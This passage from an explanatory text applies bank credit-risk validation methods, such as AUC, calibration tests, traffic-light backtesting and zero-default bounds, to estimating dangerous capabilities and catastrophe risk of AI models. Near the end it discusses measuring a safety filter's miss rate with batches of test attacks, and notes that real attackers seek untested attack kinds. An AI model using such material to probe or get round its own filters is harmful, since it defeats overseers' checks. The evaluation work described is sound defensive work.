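The areas lead to the same formula. Let π be the share of borrowers who default. Every step down the list passes either a defaulter or a non-defaulter. The steps past defaulters take up a share π of the width of the cumulative accuracy profile, and the hit rate over them averages ½ because it climbs evenly from 0 to 1. The other steps take up 1 − π, and the average hit rate over them is the AUC. So:

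area under the profile = π × ½ + (1 − π) × AUC

Subtracting the area of ½ below the diagonal leaves (1 − π) × (AUC − ½). A perfect score has an AUC of 1, so its corresponding area is (1 − π) × ½. Dividing the first area by the second cancels π and gives 2 × AUC − 1.

Both measures depend only on the order within each pair, so rescaling the scores without changing their order can't affect them. The bank could multiply all its PDs by ten or take their logarithms and the AUC would still be 0.905. Merging scores into grades changes the AUC because it creates ties. If the bank put the first five borrowers in one grade and the last five in another, 15 pairs would be in order and six would be tied, for an AUC of 18/21, or 0.857.

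The AUC also assumes that risk rises steadily with the score. Engelmann and colleagues warn that if both very high and very low values of a financial ratio signal trouble, its AUC can be close to 0.5 even though the ratio is informative. In German company accounts, they found that the change in sales relative to assets had an AUC of 0.586, which rose to 0.613 when they re-sorted the values by how much more common each was among defaulters than among other companies.

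### How much three events can show

Three defaulters can be placed in a ranking of ten borrowers in 120 ways. Only four of those arrangements have an AUC of at least 0.905: those with the defaulters in places 1, 2 and 3; 1, 2 and 4; 1, 2 and 5; or 1, 3 and 4. A score that ordered borrowers at random would do this well 3.3% of the time.

That is only a little below the 5% threshold many researchers use. If the last defaulter had been sixth instead of fifth, the figure would be 7 in 120, or 5.8%. A bank that tried five worthless scores, unrelated to each other, and kept the best would have about a 16% chance of getting an AUC of 0.905 or more. With only one default among ten borrowers, even a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in ten.

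A confidence interval leads to the same conclusion. The Basel Committee volume gives an upper limit for the variance of an estimated AUC: AUC × (1 − AUC) divided by the number of defaulters or non-defaulters, whichever is smaller. For the ten borrowers, this allows a standard error of up to 0.17 and a 95% interval from about 0.57 to 1. The calculation is rough, because it relies on a normal approximation that needs far more than three defaults, but it shows that the true ranking quality could be anything from slightly better than chance to perfect.

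Adding more cases without the event hardly makes the AUC more precise. If the score ranks cases at random, the standard deviation of the AUC is the square root of (D + N + 1) ÷ (12 × D × N), where D is the number of defaulters and N the number of non-defaulters. With three defaulters, it is 0.21 if there are seven non-defaulters and 0.17 if there are 700. With 30 defaulters and 70 non-defaulters, it is 0.06.

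Engelmann and colleagues tested a rating model on real companies and on smaller samples drawn from the same data. They estimated the intervals below by redrawing each sample thousands of times and recalculating the AUC.

| Defaulters | Other companies | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 490 | 0.872 | 0.738–0.967 |
| 20 | 480 | 0.859 | 0.780–0.923 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.813 | 0.766–0.856 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.838 | 0.798–0.875 |
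| About 825 | About 200,000 | 0.812 | 0.800–0.825 |

The sample with ten defaulters has the highest AUC by luck. A bank with only that sample would considerably overestimate its model.

The same AUC can also be much stronger evidence in one sample than in another. Joseph (2005), in *A PD Validation Framework for Basel II Internal Ratings-Based Systems*, lists 30 hypothetical borrowers, nine of whom default, with PDs from four rating methods. The best method puts 171 of the 189 pairs in order, which is an AUC of 0.905 again, but here a random order would do as well less than 0.1% of the time. Joseph first applies a chi-squared test, which compares the number of defaults in each fifth of the borrowers with the average. The test gives the same method a p-value of 5.3%, because it doesn't use the order of the fifths. The second-best method puts 169 pairs in order, and a difference of two pairs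 is no reason to prefer either method.

### Why ratios from different portfolios are not comparable

An accuracy ratio depends on the borrowers as well as the score. The invented bank from earlier had 1,000 borrowers in each of three grades, with 2, 10 and 48 defaults. Its AUC is 0.76 and its accuracy ratio 0.52. If a competitor takes all the grade A borrowers, the AUC falls to 0.67 and the accuracy ratio to 0.34, even though the remaining PDs are still exactly right and no borrower has changed grade. Both measures fall because the bank has lost its easiest pairs, in which a defaulter from a worse grade is compared with a non-defaulter from grade A.

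Changing the proportion of defaulters doesn't have this effect by itself. If the bank deleted half its non-defaulters at random, its AUC would stay about the same, so the Basel Committee volume allows comparisons between portfolios with different default rates. But it also warns that accuracy ratios, which tend to be between 50% and 80% in practice, seem to depend strongly on a portfolio's composition. The two statements are compatible as long as the portfolios differ only in how many borrowers default, not in how varied their risks are, but real portfolios usually differ in both.

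Lingo and Winkler go further in *Discriminatory power* and conclude that measures of ranking are unnecessary. They argue that if a bank has many fine grades and a correct PD for each, its ranking is already as good as the portfolio allows. The invented bank partly supports this, since its ratio of 0.34 reflects the remaining borrowers and not a fault in the rating. But the argument requires good calibration, so a developer that can't show its estimates are well calibrated still needs to check its ranking separately.

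Supervisors deal with the problem by comparing a model's current AUC with its AUC at development. The ECB's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) require banks to subtract the current AUC from the earlier one and divide the difference by the standard error of the current AUC. Suppose the AUC has fallen by 0.05. Chance alone would produce a fall this large about 1.4% of the time with 50 defaults and a standard error of 0.023, as in the German data, but 21% of the time with ten defaults and a standard error of 0.062. If a bank has few defaults, the ECB lets it combine three years of data.

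This test can still indicate a problem with the model when only the borrowers have changed, as it would for the invented bank after the grade A borrowers left.

Two scores are easiest to compare on the same cases, which the Deutsche Bundesbank treats as a requirement. Two of the rating models that Engelmann and colleagues tested differ in only one of their four financial ratios. On the full data, their AUCs were 0.812 and 0.808, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. The difference was still highly significant because the two models make nearly the same mistakes, so the same one has a slightly higher AUC on almost any sample. On the sample with 100 defaulters, however, the other model had a slightly higher AUC, and the difference was not significant.

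### General ability as a ranking of AI models

An AI developer can treat models as the cases and a model's ability to complete some expert task as the event. An obvious score to try is a measure of general ability, because benchmark results are available soon after a model is released.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare pupils who have sat different papers. In a common version, each model has an ability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope that determines how sharply scores rise with ability:

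expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 1, a model with ability 2 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. A model with ability 3 should score 88% and 50% on the same two benchmarks. A computer finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together, so two models can be placed on the same scale even if they share few benchmarks. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, since adding 100 to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

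Since the formula gives each model only one ability, it puts any two models in the same order on every benchmark. It can't describe a model that is better at biology but worse at programming than another. A developer who wants to use the index for dangerous abilities therefore has to test with other data whether the same order holds for them.

METR's time horizon, introduced earlier, also puts models in order. METR fits a curve for each model, which can be written as:

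success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^b)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the success rate is 50%. The exponent b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It can differ between models, so their order may depend on the success rate used to compare them. For example, a model with a horizon of 16 hours and b = 0.7 would rank above one with a horizon of 10 hours and b = 1.2 at 50% success. At 80% the order would reverse, because the first model could handle tasks of only up to about 2.2 hours and the second up to about 3.1 hours. The 50% horizon might matter more for an attacker who can easily retry, and the 80% horizon for one who has a single chance.

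### Does the order hold for dangerous tasks?

Tasche notes that a rating system developed for one portfolio can lose most of its power on a completely different one. A general index based mainly on mathematics and programming benchmarks has the same weakness when a developer uses it to rank models on biology. METR's tasks come mostly from software work, including machine learning and cybersecurity, so its ranking of models is more relevant to hacking and AI research than to laboratory work.

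In cybersecurity, the known results mostly agree with the general order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports tests of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. With its safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model in this area, scored 78.5% and 30.3%. OpenAI also reports that the newer model is ahead in ordinary computer use, scoring 72.6% against 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI worried that models might have seen the flaws in the exploit tests before, so it built another test with flaws from the previous three months.

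But a company's new model is easy to rank against its old one, and such easy pairs can make an index look very good. Suppose the ten cases from the start of the section are AI models in the order of a general index, and the models in places 1, 2 and 5 can complete an expert task. The last five may be years old, so that their failure would be obvious without an index. Without them, three capable models and two others remain, and only four of the six pairs between these groups are in the right order. The AUC drops from 0.905 to 0.67, and a random order would do at least as well 40% of the time. A developer deciding about a new model usually faces comparisons like these six.

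The order also becomes unreliable near the top of a test's range. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews the scores that Anthropic published with those models. On research mathematics the order is clear, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 34%, Mythos Preview at 43% and Mythos 5 at 55%. On DeepSearchQA, however, Mythos 5 scored 94.2% and Mythos Preview 94.4%, a gap too small to conclude that the older model is better at searching.

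Safeguards also complicate the ranking. Fable is Anthropic's version for general use, and its filters block the tasks of one programming benchmark on which Mythos scored between 84% and 93%. If testers leave safeguards on, success at dangerous tasks could rise with general ability and then fall among the newest models, which are the best protected. The AUC would then understate how much general ability matters, as it did for the financial ratio whose high and low values both indicated trouble. To find out what a model could do after an attacker removed its safeguards, a developer should rank models with safeguards off.

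There is less evidence for biology. The trials described earlier were mainly designed to measure how much AI helps people, not which model helps most. Their results also differed greatly between computer-based and laboratory tasks, so a ranking of models on one kind of task may not hold for the other.

Bankers routinely test a score on borrowers whose records they did not use to build it, because a score can fit chance patterns in the data it was built from. A developer could similarly leave every biology benchmark out of an index, calculate it from the rest, and count how many pairs of models it puts in the right order on biology. Ten models and 20 tasks would give 200 cases if each combination of model and task counted separately. These would provide much less evidence than 200 borrowers, though, because an index that misplaces one model will probably be wrong about it on many tasks.

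### When two leading models tie

How two leading models rank can depend on the task and the test conditions. Suppose models P and Q tie on a general index. When a company tests both on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand, P averages 80% and Q averages 65%.

Because the two models tied on the index, the company couldn't have used it alone to choose between them. One pair wouldn't discredit the index, which might still order most models correctly, and one company's tasks are a narrow sample of work. But 15 points is a large gap between models that tied, and a developer who relied on the index to judge how useful a model would be for AI research could easily miss a gap of this kind. P's lead also wouldn't show that it had reached the required level, since both models would fall short if the company expected 90% from its employees.

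Suppose the two models also take a reasoning test. With the same standard tools, P scores 75% and Q scores 68%. Q's developer then reruns the test with tools adapted to Q, and Q scores 95%.

Q's 95% can't be fairly compared with P's 75%, because Q used tools adapted to it and P used standard tools. The adapted tools added 27 points to Q's score, almost four times P's 7-point lead when both models used standard tools. (Better tools helped GPT-4 Turbo even more on the security benchmark described earlier.) Comparing the models with standard tools is fairer, but it shows only which does better with those tools, which may bring out more of one model's ability than the other's. To find out which is stronger at its best, testers would have to adapt the tools to P with the same care and run the test again.

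## Testing whether probabilities match what happened

A bank can rank borrowers by risk very well, as measured by AUC, and still use default probabilities that are ten times too high. To check calibration, the bank compares the number of defaults it expected with the number that occurred, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that large if those probabilities were correct.

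### The binomial test for one grade

Suppose a grade has n borrowers and a PD of q, and d of them default. If the PD is right and the borrowers default independently of each other, the chance of seeing at least d defaults is

P(d or more) = sum over k from d to n of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k borrowers out of n. If this chance is below a level the bank fixed beforehand, usually 5% or 1%, the bank rejects the PD as too low.

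Tasche gives an example with 1,000 borrowers, a probability of default (PD) of 1% and 19 defaults. The bank expected ten. If the PD were right, it would see 19 or more only 0.7% of the time, so it rejects the PD at the 1% level. In a rating grade of 100 borrowers with the same PD, it needs at least five defaults to reject, five times the expected number, so the test can miss large errors in small grades.

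The test also covers only one grade at a time. A bank that tests 20 accurate PDs at the 5% level should expect one false rejection, and has a 64% chance of at least one if the grades are independent.

### Testing several grades together

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines the grades into one number. For each grade, the bank squares the gap between expected and observed defaults and divides it by the variance that chance would produce. It then adds up the results:

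H = sum over grades of (n × q − d)² ÷ (n × q × (1 − q))

If all the PDs are right, each grade adds about 1 to H on average. The bank compares H with a chi-squared distribution, which describes how such sums vary by chance. With three grades and PDs fixed in advance, H exceeds 7.81 only 5% of the time if the PDs are right.

The table applies the binomial and Hosmer–Lemeshow tests to a bank with 900 borrowers.

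| Grade | Borrowers | PD | Expected defaults | Observed defaults | Variance | Contribution to H | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 1% | 5 | 8 | 4.95 | 1.8 | 13% |
| B | 300 | 3% | 9 | 14 | 8.73 | 2.9 | 7% |
| C | 100 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 9.00 | 1.0 | 20% |
| All | 900 | | 24 | 35 | 22.68 | 5.7 | About 2% |

No single grade fails the binomial test at the 5% level, and the PDs also pass the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, with H at 5.7. But every grade had more defaults than expected. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 22.68, or about 4.8, so the total of 11 more defaults than expected is 2.3 standard deviations too high.

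The Spiegelhalter test uses each borrower's own PD, so the bank doesn't have to average PDs within a grade. It starts from the Brier score. If the PDs are right, the expected score and its variance are

expected score = (1/n) × sum of p × (1 − p)

variance = (1/n²) × sum of p × (1 − p) × (1 − 2p)²

The bank subtracts the expected score from the actual one and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, the expected score is 0.0252, the actual score is 0.0364 and the standard deviation is 0.0047, which gives 2.35. This is outside the range of ±1.96 that covers 95% of chance results.

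### Why the tests disagree

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test squares the gaps, which removes their direction. With 2, 4 and 7 defaults in the three grades, H would also have been 5.7, but the PDs would have looked too high. Three grades can be wrong in many combinations of directions, and the test covers all of them.

The test of the total detects only one kind of error, a general shift up or down. Squaring its 2.3 standard deviations gives about 5.3, so the general shift accounts for nearly all of the 5.7 from the test of three quantities. But the threshold for rejecting at the 5% level is 3.84 for a test of one quantity and 7.81 for a test of three, so only the first test rejects, even though the evidence is almost the same in both.

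A test of the total can also miss errors, because errors in different grades can cancel. Suppose the grades had 13, 9 and 2 defaults. The total would be 24, as expected, and the Spiegelhalter result would be only 0.3. But H would be 20, which is very strong evidence that the PDs for grades A and C are wrong. When all the PDs are low, the Spiegelhalter test is close to a test of the total, so it misses the same errors.

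The chi-squared comparison can also be unreliable when a grade has very few expected defaults. A grade of 50 borrowers with a PD of 0.1% has 0.05 expected defaults. A single default would add 18 to H and lead the bank to reject all its PDs, even though such a grade would have a default by chance about 5% of the time.

None of these tests checks ranking. The invented bank's flat PD of 2%, for example, would pass every one. (Joseph's chi-squared test did check ranking, because it used the average default rate instead of each group's own PD.)

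### Which error a safety supervisor should fear

A supervisor can wrongly reject accurate estimates or wrongly accept estimates that are too low. The usual 5% significance level limits only the first error. This is a poor choice for a supervisor, for whom missing a danger is far worse than investigating unnecessarily, though it is reasonable for a scientist who wants to avoid announcing false discoveries.

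If the true PDs in the example were one and a half times the bank's estimates, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test at the 5% level would detect this about 60% of the time. Rejecting the PDs whenever total defaults reached 33 would detect it about 72% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. Lowering the cutoff to 31 would raise detection to about 83% and false alarms to about 9%. The lower cutoff is better if the burden of an investigation is small compared with the harm from a PD that is too low.

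In this example, the excess in the total therefore deserves more weight than the pass on the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. A supervisor should still run both tests, since only Hosmer–Lemeshow can find errors that cancel out in the total. The supervisor also needs to choose the tests and cutoffs before seeing the defaults.

### When borrowers default together

All the calculations so far assume that borrowers default independently. In a recession they don't. The Basel Committee volume models this with a single factor X, the state of the economy, which affects every borrower. The asset correlation ρ measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. In a large grade, the default rate in a given year is approximately

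default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) − √ρ × X) ÷ √(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and low values of X are bad years. With a PD of 1% and an asset correlation of 5%, the default rate is about 0.85% in a typical year and 3.2% in the worst year out of a hundred. The PD is right in both cases.

This changes how many defaults the bank must see before it can reject a PD of 1% at the 1% level. The Committee's volume gives these numbers:

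| Asset correlation | Defaults needed among 1,000 borrowers | Defaults needed among 10,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 125 |
| 5% | 35 | 322 |
| 10% | 49 | 470 |
| 20% | 77 | 755 |

If defaults are independent, having ten times as many borrowers lowers the critical default rate from 1.9% to 1.25%. With a correlation of 5%, it lowers the rate only from 3.5% to 3.2%. Adding borrowers reduces the random variation between individuals but not the variation caused by the year's conditions, which affect all of them.

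A bank that ignores the correlation will raise too many false alarms. In Tasche's example, the chance of 19 or more defaults rises from 0.7% to 11.1% when the correlation is 5% rather than zero. In the three-grade example, the chance of 35 or more defaults rises from about 2% to about 18%, so 35 defaults would no longer be strong evidence that the estimated probabilities were too low.

Allowing for the correlation makes the test miss more banks that understate their PD. Suppose the true PD is 2% and the bank claims 1%. If defaults are independent, a supervisor who rejects the claim at 19 or more defaults among 1,000 borrowers will detect the error about 62% of the time. If the correlation is 5% and the supervisor rejects at 35 or more, the detection rate is only about 12%. The Committee's volume concludes that no really powerful test of calibration exists, and that correlation may make one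 impossible.

### Judging a long-run average in a bad year

Whether the bank should allow for correlation depends partly on whether its PD is point-in-time or through-the-cycle. A point-in-time PD forecasts defaults over the coming year given the current economy. If it captures the economy well, Tasche notes, defaults may otherwise be close to independent, and the ordinary tests are suitable. A through-the-cycle PD is meant to hold on average over good and bad years, so a single year's default rate will usually differ from it.

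The Basel rules, as published by the Bank for International Settlements, require PDs for companies to be long-run averages of yearly default rates. A bank can test such a PD over several years by treating each year as one observation:

test value = (average default rate − PD) ÷ (standard deviation of yearly rates ÷ √number of years)

Suppose a grade has a PD of 1%, and its default rates over five years are 0.8%, 1.0%, 2.8%, 1.4% and 1.0%. The average is 1.4% and the standard deviation is 0.81 percentage points, which gives a standard error of 0.36. The test value is the excess of 0.4 points divided by the standard error, or 1.1. The bank would need a value of 1.64 to reject the PD at the 5% level, so it keeps the PD even though defaults were 40% higher than forecast. If the grade had 1,000 borrowers each year and the bank treated all 5,000 outcomes as independent, the excess would be 2.8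 standard deviations and the bank would reject the PD.

The multi-year test accounts better for the bad third year, but it has only five observations. The Committee's volume reports a simulation with 1,000 borrowers over five years, in which forecasts of 1% to 6% were all half a percentage point too low. At the 5% significance level, the test missed the error 37% of the time when defaults were independent and 86% of the time when they were correlated within and between years.

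A bank could use this uncertainty to excuse every bad result. The Basel rules limit the excuse in two ways. A bank must add a margin of conservatism to its PDs, with a larger margin when the data are poorer. If default rates stay above expectations, the bank must also raise its PDs.

A supervisor can also check PDs in good years. If a PD is a long-run average, the default rate should be below it when the economy is strong. A bank whose default rate already equals its PD in a boom probably has a PD that is too low, and the supervisor can object without waiting for a recession. The supervisor should judge the economy from outside evidence such as unemployment, because otherwise the bank can call any year with many defaults a bad year.

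### The traffic-light test for trading losses

Calibration is much easier for banks' trading departments, which see outcomes daily. Each day, a bank calculates its value at risk, a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) introduced three zones for the number of exceptions. The middle zone was yellow at first and is now amber. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* sets out the current version, in which the number of exceptions determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement:

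| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

The increase is roughly the amount needed to correct the suspected error. Five exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2%, so the model seems to cover 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results follow a normal distribution, the bank would need to raise its loss estimate by about 14% to cover 99%. Raising 1.50 by that much gives about 1.70.

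The Committee used three zones because no single cutoff keeps both kinds of error low. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates, assuming that days are independent:

| Supervisor acts at | Accurate model flagged | 98% model missed | 97% model missed | 95% model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 exceptions | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 exceptions | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
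| 10 exceptions | 0.03% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A model that covers 98% of days when it should cover 99% has twice as many exceptions as it should. Even with 250 outcomes a year, it will stay in the green zone almost half the time, and a supervisor who waited for the red zone would almost never catch it.

Under the 1996 framework, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier for a bank in the amber zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for example by breaking the results down by trading unit to find where the exceptions came from. For a bank in the red zone, the increase should be automatic. The Committee allows rare departures from this rule when markets change abruptly, because ten exceptions with a single cause are weaker evidence against a model than ten with separate causes.

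Such a change happened in the 2008 financial crisis. *Standard and Stressed Value at Risk Forecasting Using Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (Gross, Kruger and Toerien, 2025) reviews earlier research on how American banks' models performed. The banks had few exceptions before and after the crisis, but far more than predicted during it, often close together. A long green record in calm years had therefore given little warning of how the models would perform in the crisis.

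Gross and colleagues also cite research showing that a bank can find it cheaper to understate its risk and accept the penalty. Suppose capital is the multiplier times the bank's own loss estimate, and the estimate is 30% too low. With normally distributed results, the bank would have about 13 exceptions a year, which would put it in the red zone. It would then hold 2.00 × 0.70 = 1.40 units of capital, less than the 1.50 that an honest bank holds. The penalty alone doesn't remove the incentive, so the supervisor's power to forbid the model is essential.

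### How many cases a test needs

The chance that a test detects an error of a given size is its power. A forecaster can calculate beforehand how many cases a test needs for a chosen power. To distinguish a claimed probability p₀ from a higher true probability p₁ at the 5% level with 80% power, the usual approximation is

n = ((1.64 × √(p₀ × (1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀))²

| Claimed probability | True probability | Independent cases needed |
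|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 8,000 |
| 1% | 2% | About 800 |
| 10% | 20% | About 70 |
| 20% | 30% | About 110 |
| 50% | 60% | About 150 |

In 800 cases, the forecaster expects eight events if the probability is 1% and 16 if it is 2%. Rejecting the 1% forecast if 13 or more events occur gives a false alarm about 6% of the time and detects a true rate of 2% about 81% of the time. As a rule of thumb for rare events, detecting a doubling of the claimed rate takes enough cases to expect about eight events at that rate.

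Frontier AI models are nowhere near this. Suppose developers have released 36 comparable models and gave each a 10% chance of having some dangerous ability. They would expect 3.6 models to have it. If they rejected the forecasts at seven or more, they would raise a false alarm about 6% of the time and still miss a true rate of 20% about 40% of the time. If they had claimed 1% for each model, the most likely result would be no events at all, whether the truth was 1% or 2%. (Estimating a probability from zero events takes different methods.)

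Even 36 is too generous, because the models aren't independent. Developers use similar training methods and data, and each builds on its own earlier models. A rough correction for cases that come in groups of m, with a correlation r between outcomes in the same group, is

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If the 36 models come from six developers with six models each, and the correlation between models from the same developer is 0.5, they provide about as much information as ten independent cases. Similarities between developers would lower that number further.

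A breakthrough can make every developer's forecasts too low at once, as a recession can for banks. Banks can expect good years to follow bad ones, but a developer has no reason to assume that a year of unexpectedly fast progress will be followed by a slow one. It therefore shouldn't dismiss a year of forecasts that were too low as the bad part of a cycle.

### What an AI developer can still test

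A developer can get hundreds of outcomes from a single model by forecasting individual tasks. Before testing a new model, it could write down the chance that the model completes each task, then group tasks with similar forecasts and apply the tests above.

The developer would need to choose the test carefully, because these probabilities are much higher than most probabilities of default (PDs). Suppose it gives 100 tasks a 20% chance each and another 100 an 80% chance, and the model completes 30 and 90 of them. That is ten more than forecast in each group, and the total is 3.5 standard deviations above the forecast if the tasks are independent. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, H, is 12.5, far above the critical value of 5.99 for two groups. But the Spiegelhalter statistic is zero, so that test misses the error. Extra successes worsen the Brier score when the forecast was below 50% and improve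 it when the forecast was above 50%, and the two effects cancel in this example. For a developer worried about underestimating its models, the total and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test are safer choices.

Tasks are not fully independent either, because a model that is generally stronger than expected will do better on nearly all of them. Suppose a developer forecasts a 50% pass rate on 400 tasks. Chance differences between tasks give the pass rate a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points, but if the developer's guess about the model's general ability is typically off by 10 points, the combined standard deviation is 10.3 points. Using 4,000 tasks would reduce it only to 10.0. The extra tasks measure this model's pass rate more precisely, but they provide almost no information about how far off the forecast for the next model will be.

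Running the same tasks again adds even less information. If a model attempts 40 tasks ten times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.6, the 400 attempts provide about as much information as 63 independent ones.

A developer learns after every test round whether growth stayed within its allowance, but it needs many rounds to check that growth exceeds the allowance only one time in twenty. If the true rate were one in ten, the developer would need about 150 independent rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At four rounds a year, that would take about 37 years. The developer could forecast several benchmarks in each round, but one unexpectedly strong model would probably exceed the allowance on many of them at once, so the results would not be independent.

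Claims about frequent failures are easier to test. If a developer claims that its filter misses no more than 1% of attempts to get forbidden help, it can run 250 new test attacks every few months and apply the traffic-light zones directly. If the attacks are independent, the test has the same error rates as it does for trading losses. A filter that misses 2% would have a 44% chance of staying green in one round, but only about an 8% chance of staying green in three consecutive rounds. The developer should use different kinds of attacks, since 250 variations on one trick may all succeed or fail together.

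Such a test can measure the miss rate for the kinds of attack the developer tried. Real attackers will look for other kinds of attack and repeat whatever works, so their success rate could be much higher than 1% even if the developer's claim is perfectly calibrated on its own tests.

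## Estimating a probability when few or no events have occurred

If a bank lends to 300 companies and none defaults within a year, the observed default rate is zero. A PD of zero would be absurd, because it would mean these companies cannot fail. The tests in the previous section only check a PD that the bank already has, so they don't supply a better figure. Banks often face this problem with loans to governments and other banks, which rarely default, and in specialised lending, where they have few borrowers. AI developers face it whenever they estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

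### The bound after a clean record

Suppose each of n cases has the same probability p of the event, independently of the others. The chance that none has it is (1 − p)^n. A high p would make a clean record very lucky, so the bank chooses a confidence level γ and rules out every p that gives a clean record a chance below 1 − γ. The values that remain satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≥ 1 − γ

Taking the nth root of both sides and rearranging gives the upper confidence bound:

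p ≤ 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

If none of 300 borrowers defaults in a year, the 95% upper bound on the probability of default is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. If the probability were any higher, a year without defaults would happen less than 5% of the time. Once there are a few dozen borrowers, the 95% bound for n borrowers is close to 3 ÷ n, so halving the bound takes about twice as many borrowers.

### How a trusted ranking tightens the bound

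Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, show how a bank can learn more about default risk from a record with no defaults if it trusts its ranking of borrowers. Their example has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and no defaults. They assume only that A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C.

Under that assumption, grade A's PD is highest when all three grades are equally risky, so the bank can estimate it by treating all 800 borrowers as one group. If grade A had a PD of 1%, for example, the other grades would have at least 1% too, and 800 such borrowers would get through a year without a default only about 0.03% of the time. For grade B, the bank can use the 700 borrowers in B and C. Grade C is the riskiest, so the bank can use only the 300 borrowers in that grade. Pluto and Tasche call this "most prudent estimation"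 because each grade gets the highest PD that the ranking and the data allow.

| Grade | Own borrowers | Borrowers it can use | 95% bound from its own record | 95% bound with the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 2.95% | 0.37% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.75% | 0.43% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.99% |

The ranking makes grade A's bound eight times tighter without adding any borrowers. But the bank can't check the ranking on these data, because calculating an AUC requires at least one default. It needs other evidence, such as the score's performance on a similar portfolio that did have defaults.

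The method also works when there are a few defaults. If two borrowers in grade B and one in grade C default, the 95% bounds for grades A, B and C become 0.97%, 1.10% and 1.57%. Grade A's bound rises although none of its borrowers defaulted. Together the three bounds imply about ten defaults a year, but the bank saw three. Pluto and Tasche therefore suggest scaling the bounds down until their average equals the bound for the whole portfolio, which gives 0.74%, 0.84% and 1.22%.

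### Why the newest AI model gains nothing from the ranking

Suppose a developer has released three models, none of which has caused the event so far, and is about to release a fourth. The developer is confident that each model is riskier than the one before. An exposure is an occasion when a model could have caused the event, such as a serious attempt to misuse the model.

| Model | Own clean exposures | Exposures it can use | 95% bound |
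|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 300 | 410 | 0.73% |
| Second | 100 | 110 | 2.7% |
| Newest released | 10 | 10 | 26% |
| Unreleased | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The newest model, which is unreleased, is the developer's equivalent of grade C. A clean record for a riskier model is evidence that every safer model is also low-risk, but the 400 clean exposures of the two older models place no limit on the newest model's risk, because it could have a new ability that makes it far more dangerous.

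This problem is easier for banks than for AI developers. A bank usually has the fewest defaults in its best grades, and those are the grades for which it can use data from the others. An AI developer has the least data about the model it worries about most.

Events caused by an old model set a lower bound on the risk of any model ranked as more dangerous. If the oldest model had caused two events in ten exposures, its risk would be at least 3.7% at 95% confidence, and so would the risk of every later model. A developer that trusts its ranking therefore has to take incidents with old models seriously when it judges new ones, although the absence of such incidents doesn't show that the new models are safe.

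### What counts as an exposure

The 26% limit assumes ten real exposures, and exposures are easy to overcount. An exposure requires someone who wants to cause the harm and could plausibly do so with the model's help, and a developer who would find out. Ten million requests for recipes are therefore no evidence about bioweapons. If developers notice only half of all events, ten exposures with no noticed event limit the chance of a *noticed* event to 26%, so the chance of any event could be as high as 52%.

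A developer might instead count time. One year without a catastrophe contains 365 clean days, and the 95% bound on the daily risk is 0.8%, which sounds reassuring. Over the following year, though, a daily risk of 0.8% adds up to a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. Treating the year as a single exposure gives the same 95%. In general, after n clean exposures the bound on the chance of at least one event in the next m is

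1 − (1 − γ)^(m/n)

The estimated risk depends only on the ratio of future to past exposures, so dividing the past record into smaller units doesn't change it. To bound the yearly risk at 1%, a developer would need about 300 model-years without an event. Ten similar models running side by side would take 30 years to accumulate them, too late for the estimate to be useful.

Engineers who assess self-driving cars have the same difficulty. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo's cars had driven themselves more than 20 million miles. If the standard were one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to meet it at 95% confidence. After 20 million such miles, the 95% upper bound on the fatal crash rate would still be about 15 times the standard.

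### When a new model can borrow evidence

A developer can use an older model's record as evidence about a new model if there is a good argument that the new one is no riskier. That argument is easiest to make when both models share the same underlying network. If a company sells one network under two names with different filters, tests with the filters off apply to both. The argument is slightly weaker for a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, because the smaller model could be better at something.

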